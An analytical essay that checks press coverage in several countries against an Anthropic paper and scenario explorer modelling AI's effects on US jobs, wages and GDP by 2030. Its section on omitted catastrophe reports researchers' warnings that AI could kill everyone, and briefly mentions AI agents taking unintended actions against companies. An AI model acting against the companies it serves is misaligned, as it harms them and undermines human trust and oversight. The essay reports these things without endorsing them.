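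Capital also gets most of the gain in the milder scenarios, about 90 percent in the substantial one and a little under 80 percent in the modest one. The amounts are much smaller, and workers as a group still gain slightly.

The elasticity matters far more to workers than to owners. The paper's GDP and labor-share figures for the extreme scenario imply that capital income rises by around 80 percent at every elasticity in the table. Total pay falls by about 17 percent if the elasticity is 1 and rises by about 17 percent if it is infinite. When capital is scarce, owners have less of it but earn more on each unit, and the two effects roughly cancel. Workers have no similar offset. In standard theory, capital eventually becomes plentiful, its return falls back to normal, and the productivity gains go to wages. But the paper's scenarios end in 2030, largely because the model leaves out rapid advances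 in robotics.

Governments could redistribute some of the money in the meantime. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. That is about $4 trillion a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, and they know of no precedent for such a response to new technology. But it would be affordable, because the gain is nearly three times the cognitive workers' loss. They also tried a case in which AI has the substantial scenario's reach, use and gain per task, but automates as much as in the extreme scenario, creates no new tasks for people, and leaves displaced workers with the same poor chances of being hired elsewhere. Capital is scarce, with an elasticity of 1. GDP is still 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but compensating cognitive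 workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

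## The job-loss headlines: "one in five jobs gone" and "14% of workers"

Other outlets took their headlines from the job losses in the extreme scenario. Business Today, an Indian business magazine, published *Rapid AI growth threatens to unemployment spike beyond historic recession levels* (2026) on 10 September, a day after the paper came out. Euronews followed on 11 September with *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, published Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) on 22 September.

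All three headlines contain "could" or "threatens", but none mentions the extreme scenario or the two milder ones, in which the unemployment rate among cognitive workers is 2.9 and 4.5 percent. The word "rapid" in Business Today's headline is the closest any of them comes to stating a condition. Jassem's headline also omits the country and the company, but the line beneath it names both and adds that Anthropic considered "three levels of AI disruption". Horsley's report for NPR has no figure in its headline, and he introduces the 14 percent with the words "At the other extreme".

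### Jobs lost and people unemployed

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent between mid-2026 and January 2030. The unemployment rate reaches 17.9 percent among people who began in cognitive occupations and 11.9 percent among all workers. Employment in other occupations grows by about 13 percent, a figure derived from the other three. The fall in cognitive jobs and the cognitive unemployment rate are easy to confuse because both are roughly one in five. The table shows these percentages as numbers of people.

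| Out of every 100 people in the labor force | Without AI | Extreme scenario, January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a cognitive occupation | 60 | 47 |
| Working in any other occupation | 36 | 41 |
| Unemployed, from a cognitive occupation | 2 | 10 |
| Unemployed, from another occupation | 2 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 60 cognitive jobs disappear (the 21.5 percent), other occupations add five jobs, and unemployment rises by eight people. The cognitive unemployment rate is the ten people looking for work divided by the 57 who either have a cognitive job or came from one. The paper's abstract describes this rate as "nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed". The US labor force is roughly 170 million people, so the scenario has about 22 million fewer cognitive jobs, 8 million more jobs elsewhere and 14 million more people out of work.

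### "One in five"

Jassem's "one in five white-collar jobs" is a fair description of the 21.5 percent fall. The paper measures employment as a share of the labor force. Because the labor force grows slightly over the period, the number of jobs falls a little less, by between 20 and 21 percent. A headline writer could have reached the same words by mistaking the 17.9 percent unemployment rate for the share of jobs lost.

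"White-collar" is a reasonable translation of "cognitive", though the official classification also counts supermarket cashiers as cognitive workers. "In four years" is as imprecise here as in the Tom's Hardware headline, since January 2030 was little more than three years away when Jassem's article came out.

The claim "one in five jobs gone" is false without the word "white-collar". In the extreme scenario, 88.1 of every 100 people in the labor force are working, compared with 96.2 on the no-AI path. That is a fall of 8.4 percent, or one job in twelve. If one in five of all jobs had gone, about 77 would be working. The headline makes the loss about two and a half times as large as it is in the model because it leaves out the occupations that grow.

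### NPR's 14 percent

Horsley's figure of nearly 14 percent is smaller than Jassem's one in five because it is a share of all workers, not just cognitive ones. Cognitive workers make up 62.4 percent of employment, and 21.5 percent of 62.4 is 13.4. Horsley also reported that fewer than half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

The scenario explorer uses the same way of counting. In a chart that matches the substantial scenario, Anthropic shows knowledge workers falling from 62.2 percent of all workers to 59.7 percent by 2030, and labels the 2.5-point difference "displaced". The chart splits this into 1.8 points for workers who have "crossed over" to another occupation and 0.7 points for those who "still need to move".

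Under these definitions, 13.4 percent of workers are displaced in the extreme scenario; 5.0 percent have crossed over and 8.4 percent have not. A little over a third of the displaced have therefore found new work, which agrees with Horsley's "less than half". In the substantial scenario, almost three quarters have. Horsley's "nearly 14%" is slightly higher than 13.4, perhaps because he used a different starting point. The chart begins in 2026, when AI has already removed a few cognitive jobs. Measured from the model's starting share of 62.4 percent, the loss is 13.6 percent.

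The figure is sound, but "losing their jobs" wrongly suggests that the model counts dismissals. It compares the number of cognitive jobs at two dates, and some of those jobs disappear because an employer doesn't replace someone who has left. The model also doesn't follow individuals, as some of the paper's reviewers pointed out. The 8.4 percent are the additional people without work in January 2030, some of whom may have lost their jobs only a few weeks earlier.

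### "Mass unemployment" and past recessions

"Mass unemployment" has no agreed threshold, but most readers would probably apply the term to a national rate of 11.9 percent. Euronews at least paired the term with the growth in the same scenario.

Business Today's "beyond historic recession levels" is harder to defend. It seems to combine two phrases from the explorer, where Anthropic writes that unemployment in the extreme scenario has risen "beyond typical recessionary levels" and that it "could spike to historic levels". Exceeding the level of a typical recession is a much weaker claim than exceeding that of every past one. A rate of 11.9 percent would exceed the annual average in any postwar US recession, but the monthly rate reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, and about a quarter of the labor force was out of work at the worst point of the Great Depression.

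Korinek and colleagues make a similar comparison for cognitive workers alone, calling their 17.9 percent unemployment rate "stunning" and "far above any postwar rate in the United States". This is true if they mean the national rate. Some groups have had higher rates, and more than a quarter of construction workers were unemployed in early 2010. But construction is a small part of the economy, while cognitive occupations employ most of the country's workers.

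### How the model gets from automation to unemployment

Before AI, 62.4 of every 100 units of work (measured by the wages people earn for them) are cognitive. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, AI handles 30 of these cognitive units. It does 27 by itself and helps people with the other three, making them 2.2 times as fast. That work becomes cheaper, so employers want about 1.5 times as much of it. They still need two thirds of the workers who did it before, so people lose the equivalent of one more unit of work.

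That leaves people with 34.4 units of cognitive work and the same 37.6 units of other work. If they could change occupations freely, they would split between the two in that proportion. Just under 48 in every 100 would do cognitive work, down from 62, so cognitive employment would fall by 23 percent even if nobody had trouble finding a job.

The size of this fall depends heavily on the assumption that AI creates no new cognitive tasks for people. If it created one for every two it automated, as in the modest scenario, the same calculation would give a fall of about 10 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, demand for a task that gets cheaper never rises enough to keep all of its workers busy. Exposed occupations therefore cannot grow, as some reviewers thought they might, whatever users enter for the other settings.

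Lower demand does not have to cause unemployment if pay falls enough. In the extreme scenario, cognitive pay would have to fall more than 40 percent below the no-AI path for employers to keep almost everyone. But pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year, and the level keeps falling as AI spreads. By January 2030, cognitive pay is only 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, and at that wage employers want many fewer cognitive workers than there are.

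Employers first reduce their numbers by not replacing people who leave. Normally, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month and look for another. The paper calls these departures quits, although it sets their rate from data that also include ordinary dismissals. Layoffs begin only when employers need to shrink faster than that. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by an average of 0.1 percent a month, so unreplaced departures should be enough and AI should cause hardly any layoffs. Unemployment still rises, because people who leave find fewer cognitive jobs open to them. In the extreme scenario, the fall averages almost 0.6 percent a month, and nearly all of it comes after 2027. Employers then have to lay people off, partly because people leave their jobs less often when prospects are poor. In the model, more than half of normal departures respond to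 prospects in this way.

Unemployed people can look for work in either group, but a cognitive worker's search in the other group is discounted. The normal discount factor, 0.17, comes from government survey data for 2010 to 2019. Among unemployed people who found work, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations took a job in the other group, and 11 percent moved in the opposite direction. The extreme scenario uses a factor of only 0.04, but it is more optimistic about hiring. It assumes that employers in growing occupations advertise half of the extra jobs they want to fill each month, compared with a quarter in the substantial scenario and a tenth in the modest one.

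Because of this discount, the ten in every 100 people in the labor force who are unemployed cognitive workers together count as only 0.4 of a person in the market for other jobs. Adding the unemployed from the other occupations brings the effective pool of applicants to about 2.0 per 100, less than the 2.4 of normal times. A building firm or a restaurant would therefore have a smaller effective pool than it has today, even with nearly 12 percent of the labor force out of work. This is how the scenario combines high unemployment with pay in other occupations 33.6 percent above the no-AI path. Those occupations employ about 13 percent more people in the scenario, compared with 39 percent more if workers could move freely.

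Korinek and colleagues give two arguments for going below the measured 0.17. The first is that the average combines occupations with very different rates. Among unemployed people who find work, 28 percent of those from sales and office jobs leave the cognitive occupations, compared with only 10 percent of managers and professionals. The lower share would imply a discount of about 0.09. The second argument is that moving will be harder when a large part of the group is looking for work at once. This may partly double-count the problem, because the model's hiring formula already makes jobs harder to get when more people are looking for each opening.

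Neither argument leads to 0.04 in particular, and the paper labels the value an assumption. It looks severe, because the other occupations include drivers, cooks, cleaners, warehouse workers and home health aides as well as electricians, and many of these jobs need little training. By 2030 they would also pay about 50 percent more than cognitive work, so displaced workers would have a strong reason to take them and short-staffed employers a strong reason to train newcomers. With a higher value, more people would have moved into these jobs and the unemployment rates in the headlines would be lower.

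The model may also overstate unemployment because it keeps everyone in the labor force. According to the paper, much of the past movement between occupations happened as people entered or left the labor force. Some displaced workers would retire early, return to education or stop looking for work. They would not count as unemployed, so the rate could stay well below 11.9 percent even if just as many jobs disappeared.

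### Fewer jobs or lower pay

The paper reruns the extreme scenario with different degrees of wage rigidity and the same assumptions about AI. In the table, rigidity is the share of the gap between actual and full-employment pay that remains after a year. Pay adjusts immediately at zero, while at 0.9 it takes about seven years to close half the gap.

| Extreme scenario, January 2030 | Rigidity 0 | 0.5 (the paper's choice) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
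|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, % from the no-AI path | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | +2.8 |
| Wage in all other occupations, % from the no-AI path | +70.1 | +33.6 | +25.8 | +21.1 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | −1.3 | −21.5 | −25.9 | −28.5 |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers, % | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers, % | 3.1 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 |

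So the same AI could remove almost no cognitive jobs or more than a quarter of them. With fully flexible pay, cognitive unemployment is slightly below its normal 2.9 percent, and Jassem's headline would have been about pay instead of job losses. Teachers, managers and clerks would earn roughly a third of what builders and cooks earn, although the model starts both groups on the same wage.

Fully flexible pay is unrealistic because, even with inflation of 2.5 percent a year, the average cognitive salary in dollars would have to fall by about a third in three and a half years. The evidence the paper cites is mixed on whether the true rigidity is nearer 0.5 or 0.9. Employers usually change base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests around 0.9. But pay for new hires follows productivity closely, and displaced workers who find another job typically accept 10 to 20 percent less.

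Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expect pay to be more flexible after a shock that is large, obvious and permanent. They point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that real wages fell by several percent in 2021–23 because pay rises lagged behind prices. At 0.5, pay falls after inflation, but with inflation of 2.5 percent the average cognitive salary in dollars would still be about 2 percent higher in January 2030 than in mid-2026. Employers could achieve most of the fall by freezing pay, although some might have to cut it because the damage is concentrated in the last two years. So 0.5 is plausible, but a higher value is too, and it would make the job losses worse than the headlines suggested.

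In the substantial scenario, the choice of rigidity matters much less. Raising the rigidity from 0.5 to 0.9 deepens the fall in cognitive employment from 3.9 to 5.0 percent and increases cognitive unemployment from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. Overall unemployment rises from 4.6 to 5.2 percent, which is still ordinary by US standards.

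## How "scenario" became "forecast" in Russian, Chinese, Japanese and South Asian coverage

Several outlets in Russia, China and South Asia described Anthropic's scenarios as a forecast or prediction, though the articles were often more careful than the headlines. In Pakistan, The News International's *Anthropic’s new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026) came out on the day of the release. In India, Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* and a report in the newspaper Mathrubhumi both drew on the news agency ANI. The Russian technology site CNews followed on 11 September with *Создатели Claude* (2026) ("The creators of Claude"). Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) covered the explorer for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *Anthropic又发文：AI时代的经济会是什么样子？*. Yana Lubnina (Лубнина, 2026) discussed the scenarios on the radio station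 of the Russian business daily Kommersant in *Главная интрига в том, кто получит долю в пироге куда большего размера*.

| Outlet | Date | Headline in English | Main verb or noun | Scenario behind the leading figure | Tells readers that the authors attach no probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The News International | 9 September | Anthropic's new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy by 2030 | "predicts" | Extreme (14% of workers lose their jobs) | No |
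| Open Magazine | 10 September | AI could boost US economy but squeeze jobs and wages, Anthropic warns | "warns" | Substantial (GDP 8.3% higher) | No |
| Mathrubhumi | 10 September | Anthropic's extreme scenario projects 15% annual GDP growth (subheading) | "projects" | Extreme | No |
| CNews | 11 September | Creators of Claude: AI will make the economy grow, but wages will fall | спрогнозировали ("forecast") | Extreme (pay falls by over 10%) | Yes |
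| Bao (Wallstreetcn) | Mid-September | Anthropic publishes again: what will the economy of the AI era look like? | 预测 ("forecast"), near the end | Extreme (growth of 15%) | No |
| Lubnina (Kommersant FM) | 19 October | The main question is who will get a share of a much bigger pie | построили прогноз ("built a forecast") | Modest (GDP 1.5% higher) | No |

These outlets vary in country and type but are not a representative sample of the coverage. Gigazine in Japan and the Russian site 3DNews also covered the release. The 3DNews headline of 12 September used a verb meaning "forecast".

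### Kommersant's "forecast"

Lubnina's headline comes from the last line of her column and mentions neither Anthropic nor AI. The page's browser title is more definite: "Anthropic economists: AI will increase demand for manual labor by 2030". She opens with the claim that people who work with their hands will win, which she attributes to economists who "построили прогноз" ("built a forecast") of how things will develop by 2030.

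All three scenarios support that claim, since employment and pay outside the cognitive occupations rise in each, but this result depends heavily on the model's assumption that AI does not affect physical tasks.

Most of her figures are right or nearly right. She gives 1.5 percent for the modest scenario's extra GDP, where the paper has 1.6, and correctly reports that workers' share of each dollar falls to 45 cents in the extreme scenario. Her description of the substantial scenario is confusing. She says the economy "вырастет вдвое быстрее обычного, +8%" ("will grow twice as fast as usual, +8%"), and listeners would probably take 8 percent to be the growth rate. In the paper, the growth rate is 5.4 percent, and 8 percent is how much larger GDP is than it would be without AI.

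The column has no comment from an outside expert and doesn't mention unemployment. Lubnina writes that wages will rise in any case, though unevenly. That is true of the average wage, but not of cognitive workers' wages in the extreme scenario. So Kommersant's audience heard about a much richer country that has to decide how to share its wealth, while Jassem's readers in The National learned from the same scenario that one in five white-collar jobs could disappear.

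Near the end, Lubnina comes closer to the authors' own description. She calls the work "скорее размышления" ("more like reflections") on how events might develop, and adds that the model leaves out many factors, such as government policy.

The Russian word прогноз is also somewhat looser than "prediction". Russia's economy ministry publishes its official прогноз in several variants, so a Russian reader would not find a forecast made up of three scenarios contradictory. But the ministry labels one variant the base case, and the government builds its budget on it. Readers used to this format might look for a base case in Anthropic's work, which has none. Lubnina calls the substantial scenario "средний" ("middle" or "average"), while CNews puts the modest one under the heading "Базовый сценарий" ("Base scenario"). Each label suggests that its scenario is the most likely.

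### "Predicts", "projects" and "warns"

CNews contradicts itself within a few paragraphs. Citing The Guardian, it first says that Anthropic's analysts "спрогнозировали" ("forecast") that workers' incomes would almost stop growing by 2030. It then says that the scenarios "не являются прогнозами" ("are not forecasts") and translates the authors' statement that they attach no probabilities to them. No other report in the table includes that statement. CNews also gives the paper's definition of cognitive work and its exact results for the modest scenario.

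The News International dropped a similar caution from its apparent source, NPR. Horsley had told NPR's audience that the authors do not predict which outcome is more likely. The News International's report follows NPR's closely, including the "nearly 14%" of workers and the growth at "more than seven times" the current pace. In NPR's headline, which Michigan Public also ran, the model "seeks to test" how AI could affect the economy. The News International changed this to "predicts", the verb that Tom's Hardware used five days later. The News International's reporter, Ruqia Shahid, quoted two passages from the paper, so she may have had access to the authors' statement about probabilities.

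That statement was easier for others to miss. Korinek and colleagues put it in the paper's introduction, but it does not appear in the explorer, which supplied the quotations in both Indian reports and most of Bao's article. All three used the explorer's line "The future is not predetermined", which is a much weaker disclaimer, because a forecaster who thought the extreme scenario 90 percent likely could say the same thing.

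Open Magazine's "warns" is easier to defend than "predicts", because people can reasonably warn of something they consider unlikely, and Korinek and colleagues write in their conclusion that preparing for disruption is "the prudent course". Open Magazine also kept "could" in its headline and described the results as "modelled possibilities" that depend on how AI develops and how widely people adopt it. But both Indian reports call the release an "economic outlook", which is what the IMF and the OECD call their regular forecasts.

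Bao's headline is a question, and the article mostly refers to 情景 ("scenarios") or 剧本 ("scripts"). The word 预测 ("forecast") appears only near the end, where Bao calls the results a slightly cruel forecast. Bao's subheadings in Wallstreetcn are less restrained and present the explorer's four numbered findings as "四个残酷真相" ("four cruel truths") about 2030. Bao also writes that unemployment in the extreme scenario could reach "历史最高水平" ("the highest level in history"). This claim is stronger than the explorer's "historic levels", and it is false because the rate in the Great Depression was about twice as high.

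### Missing conditions

CNews' headline uses only the extreme scenario and presents it as a forecast, saying that wages "упадут" ("will fall") without a "could" or any mention of a scenario. In the paper, the average wage ends higher than it would without AI in every scenario, and only cognitive workers in the extreme scenario take a large pay cut. The summary below the headline adds that demand for software developers, analysts and operators "рухнет" ("will collapse"). The model has no separate results for these occupations, and in the substantial scenario cognitive employment as a whole falls by only 3.9 percent. Mathrubhumi also leads with a figure from the extreme scenario, but it names the scenario in the same sentence.

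The two Indian reports, in Open Magazine and Mathrubhumi, describe AI in the substantial scenario as "performing" half of all knowledge work by 2030. Anthropic wrote that AI would be "capable of doing half" and that most of the work would still happen without it. AI does or assists about half of cognitive work only in the extreme scenario. Both reports therefore paired the extreme scenario's amount of AI use with the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent gain in GDP, which makes AI seem much less productive than the model assumes. Their sentences are nearly identical, so the mistake probably came from ANI. Lubnina and Bao both got this right, and Lubnina adds that AI "будет применяться не везде" ("will not be used everywhere").

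Bao also reported that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, a condition that Lubnina and the South Asian outlets left out. That condition matters for judging how seriously to take the 15 percent growth rate.

The headline of Euronews' Russian version of the article includes "может" ("may"). But in the link's description, Euronews calls the work a "прогноз" ("forecast") and refers to "потерей работы для пятой части сотрудников" ("a fifth of employees losing their jobs"). The description omits the word "cognitive", so a loss of one job in twelve becomes one in five.

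### Growth rates and baselines

Bao's summary describes the substantial scenario as "GDP翻倍的重大变革" ("a major transformation in which GDP doubles"), but the article itself correctly has "经济增速翻倍" ("the growth rate doubles"). In the paper's substantial scenario, GDP rises by about 16 percent over the model's three and a half years. Doubling in that time would require growth of about 22 percent a year, faster than in the extreme scenario. Even the article's wording slightly understates growth in the final year, which is 5.4 percent, or 2.7 times the normal rate. Wallstreetcn also uses the summary as the text for shared links, so more people may have seen the wrong version than the right one.

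The article reports the extreme scenario's final-year growth rate as an average, "年均GDP增速高达15%" ("average annual GDP growth as high as 15%"). The scenario's average is about 10 percent a year, because growth runs at roughly 8 percent until the start of 2029 and then speeds up. Growth of 15 percent a year from mid-2026 would raise GDP by 63 percent, to about $51 trillion instead of the scenario's $44.4 trillion. In the explorer, growth rates "reach 15% a year", and both Indian reports kept "reach". The Russian description on Euronews' page has "ростом ВВП на 15%" ("GDP growth of 15%") without "a year", so a reader might think that 15 percent is the total increase by 2030.

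Wages caused a similar problem, because the paper measures them against an economy in which pay keeps rising. The explorer describes cognitive workers' wages in the substantial scenario as "essentially flat", next to a chart showing how far wages differ from the no-AI path. Lubnina writes that these workers' income will "стоять на месте" ("stand still"), and Bao that their wages will "停滞不前" ("stagnate"). Neither mentions the comparison with the no-AI path. In the model, cognitive pay ends 0.3 percent below that path, so it still grows by 5 to 6 percent after inflation from mid-2026.

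The same misunderstanding affected reports of workers' total income in the extreme scenario. That income keeps growing at close to its normal rate and ends about 7 percent higher than in mid-2026. But Anthropic describes it in the explorer as "barely changed by 2030", and Bao repeats this. CNews' claim that incomes will almost stop growing may also come from that description, by way of The Guardian.

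### From the United States to "economies"

Mathrubhumi's first paragraph is about AI and economic growth, without naming a country. The second specifies the United States, but the article ends with a "potential trade-off facing economies as AI advances". The model's settings are American, including the mix of occupations and how quickly unemployed people find work. In India, more than two in five workers are in farming, which the model treats as work AI can't do, so the extreme scenario's assumption that AI can do half of all tasks would be much harder to meet there.

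The paper's elasticity of capital supply would not carry over easily either, because it relies partly on foreign investors. If every country tried to expand at once, they would compete for the same money and chips, and each would probably get less.

Indian readers have a particular reason to care about the American result, since much of India's outsourcing industry does cognitive work for American companies. If AI took over that work, some of the lost jobs would be in Bengaluru or Hyderabad. The model doesn't include foreign trade in services, so it can't be used to estimate how many.

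## The criticism that the model leaves out catastrophe

On the day the paper came out, the technology site Gizmodo attacked it for leaving out human extinction. Gizmodo's headline, *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*, continues "Leaves Off the 'Everybody Dies' Outcome". The night before, three Anthropic researchers had said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Gizmodo imagines the company's communications staff wondering whether the model covers this possibility and whether to address it, and concludes that "Anthropic went with no to both of those questions".

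Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) collected the researchers' statements. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, or research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

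Gizmodo objects to both the range of futures in the model and Anthropic's cheerful description of them. It summarizes the results as "a-okay in most cases" and mocks the idea that even the bad outcomes make society richer. "Most cases" is a poor summary because the three scenarios have no probabilities, but Anthropic uses similar wording in the explorer, where it writes that unemployment stays within historical ranges "in most scenarios", meaning two of the three.

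Gizmodo's article gets some details wrong. It calls the model part of the Economic Index, a separate Anthropic project that measures how people use AI now. It also gives the model's extreme as an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment. In the paper's extreme scenario, GDP is 40 percent higher than in mid-2026 and unemployment is 11.9 percent, so Gizmodo's figures probably come from moving the explorer's settings to their limits.

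### What Anthropic disclosed

Gizmodo is right that the model does not include catastrophe, but wrong that Anthropic did not address it. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks first among the forces they omit, ahead of political economy, business cycles and financial disruption. They say all of these "could be important in any of our scenarios". Axios reported the omission on the same day as Gizmodo and linked to the researchers' warning, which Tom's Guide also reported.

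The caveat also appears in the explorer, but only in the disclaimer at the bottom. Just above that, a short paragraph in the main text covers the model's limits, but its only example is the absence of highly capable robots. The introduction has no caveat. In it, Anthropic tells visitors that in the fastest-growing scenarios "society is far wealthier", and that the challenge is therefore to share the gains broadly.

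Anthropic did not hide the omission, but it made an unconditional claim that depends on it. Economists are not expected to include disasters such as nuclear war in growth forecasts, but here the same technology would cause both the growth and the catastrophe. Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems with that ability. The omission therefore matters little in the modest scenario but a great deal in the extreme one, where Anthropic says society is richest.

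The estimate from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, also covers a different period from the model. If his 10 percent were spread evenly over ten years, 3 to 4 percentage points would fall before January 2030, when the model ends. But he would presumably give a much higher figure for a world that already had self-improving AI by then, and he might not agree that the main challenge in that world was sharing the gains.

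Before it released the model, Anthropic (2026) had already concluded in its June *Economic Policy Framework* that the central challenge was to share the gains widely, not to stimulate growth. The model illustrates this view but can't test it, because growth doesn't fail in any of the scenarios.

Adding extinction to the model as a GDP of zero would not have helped much. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 percent above the no-AI path, so even with a 24 percent chance that everyone dies, expected GDP would still be slightly higher than without AI. Few people would accept that bet, because GDP doesn't measure what they would lose. Economists have other ways to study the trade-off, and Jones, who co-wrote the paper, published an article in 2024 on how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. A clause such as "if nothing goes badly wrong" in the explorer's introduction would have been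 enough.

### Why GDP is always higher with AI

GDP ends up above the no-AI path in all three scenarios because AI in the model can only make tasks cheaper. The factors behind the productivity gain, such as AI's reach and the saving on each task, cannot be negative, and the extra capital that automation attracts adds to output.

In the model, only unemployment lowers GDP, and it never cancels the gain from AI. Even when cognitive workers' pay adjusts very slowly and layoffs are at their worst, GDP in the extreme scenario is 29.2 percent above the no-AI path. In the substantial scenario, the smallest gain that Korinek and colleagues report is 6.4 percent, when capital is scarce. GDP would fall below the no-AI path only if AI put many people out of work while saving almost nothing.

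A catastrophe would reduce the number of workers, destroy equipment or disrupt production, and the model has no setting for any of these. In the model, the labor force grows at the same rate with or without AI. Yet Anthropic lists "AI grows the economy in every scenario" as the first of the explorer's four findings. That statement is closer to an assumption than a finding, and the model is mainly useful for estimating how large the gain would be.

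The same problem applies to disasters far smaller than extinction. Nolan mentions a series of incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unintended actions against companies. She suggests that these have already damaged trust and might slow adoption. A user of the explorer could represent slower adoption by lowering the setting for use, which would reduce GDP. But GDP would still be above the no-AI path, because the model doesn't count the damage from the incidents themselves.

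### The other omissions

The paper and the explorer's disclaimer name many other things that the model leaves out. Korinek and colleagues rarely estimate how much each would change the results, but the way the model works suggests the direction of the change for most of them.

| Left out of the model | Likely effect on GDP | Likely effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower spending by people who lose work | Lower | More unemployment, including outside cognitive work |
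| Demand created by building data centers | Higher while building lasts | More jobs, especially in construction |
| Recession or financial crash | Lower | More unemployment; lower wages if investment dries up |
| Political opposition to AI | Lower | Less displacement |
| Rapid progress in robotics | Higher | Lower pay and fewer openings outside cognitive work |
| AI research that makes AI better | Higher | Faster displacement |
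| Savers demanding higher returns when growth is fast | Lower | Lower wages |
| Rising productivity of older machines and software | Higher | A larger share of income |
| Differences between workers in the same group | Slightly lower | Much larger losses for some people |

The model's omissions bias its scenarios in different directions. In the extreme scenario, though, most of the omitted factors would make the outcome worse for workers, whether they raised or lowered GDP.

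The model leaves out two effects that could push demand in opposite directions before 2030. It omits the effect of layoffs on spending, so its unemployment figures are too low. But several reviewers asked Anthropic to be clearer that the model also omits the extra demand from building data centers, which would raise employment while construction continues. A crash could then reverse that gain. Gizmodo criticizes the model for ignoring a possible AI bubble. This criticism is stronger than the article's criticism about extinction, because a collapse in investment is an ordinary economic event that a model of this kind could include. Such a collapse would cut off the capital that keeps average wages up in the scenarios.

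Robotics would change the results for workers most clearly. In the extreme scenario, displaced cognitive workers look for jobs in occupations that AI does not affect, where pay is a third higher than it would have been. Capable robots would raise output further but also compete for those jobs.

The model also has no way for AI research to improve AI. In the model, AI helps research mainly by making the economy richer, which increases the research budget. In the extreme scenario, this adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of productive ideas by 2030. The larger budget would eventually add 10 percent, but that would take decades. Korinek and colleagues say their estimates of AI's effect on innovation are probably a lower bound.

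State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026), an unsigned article on a site run by the content company Outlever, compares this result with Anthropic's claim that AI could compress a century of progress into a few years, and calls the 0.6 percent "a rounding error". The contrast is real and comes from how the authors set up the model. They put the gains from self-improving AI into the setting for productivity per task. GDP would also miss much of the value of better medicine. If AI did speed up its own development, growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario, and the systems that worry Hubinger would arrive sooner.

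Differences within each group matter less for GDP than for individual people. The model gives everyone in cognitive work the same wage, so pay in some occupations could fall much more than the average of 11.5 percent, while pay in others could rise. Korinek and colleagues cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on why this happens. Pay rises when a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, because the remaining work needs more expertise. It falls when the machine takes over the expert parts, because more people can do what is left. The same AI could therefore have opposite effects on the pay of a paralegal and a senior lawyer.

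GDP was never designed to measure the help people get from AI at home, for example with taxes or children's homework. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to this help, so the scenarios probably understate how much AI improves people's lives.

### Do average wages rise?

The explorer's third finding is that average wages rise in all three scenarios. State of AI objected that this "fails at a setting its own paper runs", referring to the capital supply elasticity. Changing that elasticity also changes the GDP figures but never eliminates the gain in GDP.

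| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 (the paper's choice) | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: average wage, % from the no-AI path | −1.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| Substantial: net return on capital, % a year | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Extreme: average wage, % from the no-AI path | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
| Extreme: net return on capital, % a year | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

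The table shows how workers and owners of capital divide the savings from AI. If the return on capital didn't change, the whole gain would go to wages. Each 1 percent rise in that return, measured before wear and tear, lowers the average wage by about two thirds of a percent, because labor starts with 60 percent of income and capital with 40. In the substantial scenario, AI's savings are enough to raise the average wage by about 5.5 percent. With an elasticity of 1, however, the return on capital rises by nearly 10 percent, which lowers the average wage by more than the savings raise it.

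Automation can lower wages even when it makes the economy more productive. When AI takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to capital, however little the company saves by switching. If the saving is small and capital is scarce, workers lose the task and gain little from cheaper goods. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

The negative wage figures in the table are still measured against a path on which pay keeps growing. In the substantial scenario with an elasticity of 1, the average wage after inflation would be about 4 percent higher in January 2030 than in mid-2026, while in the extreme scenario it would be about 4 percent lower. Korinek and colleagues did not publish a modest case with scarce capital, but their approximate formula suggests that the average wage would hardly change.

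State of AI says the change from 3 to 1 halves the elasticity, but it cuts it to a third. (The paper's own value of 3 is half of an earlier estimate, which may explain the mistake.) Halving it would give 1.5, a value the paper doesn't report. Interpolating between the published results puts the average wage about level with the no-AI path in the substantial scenario and roughly 2 percent below it in the extreme one. The criticism therefore still holds after this correction, but the effect is much smaller than State of AI suggests.

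The reason given for choosing 3 is that companies can build computing capacity quickly and finance it from around the world. That reason applies only to part of the capital stock. The model has only one kind of capital, so it treats power stations and office buildings as if companies could add them as easily as chips.

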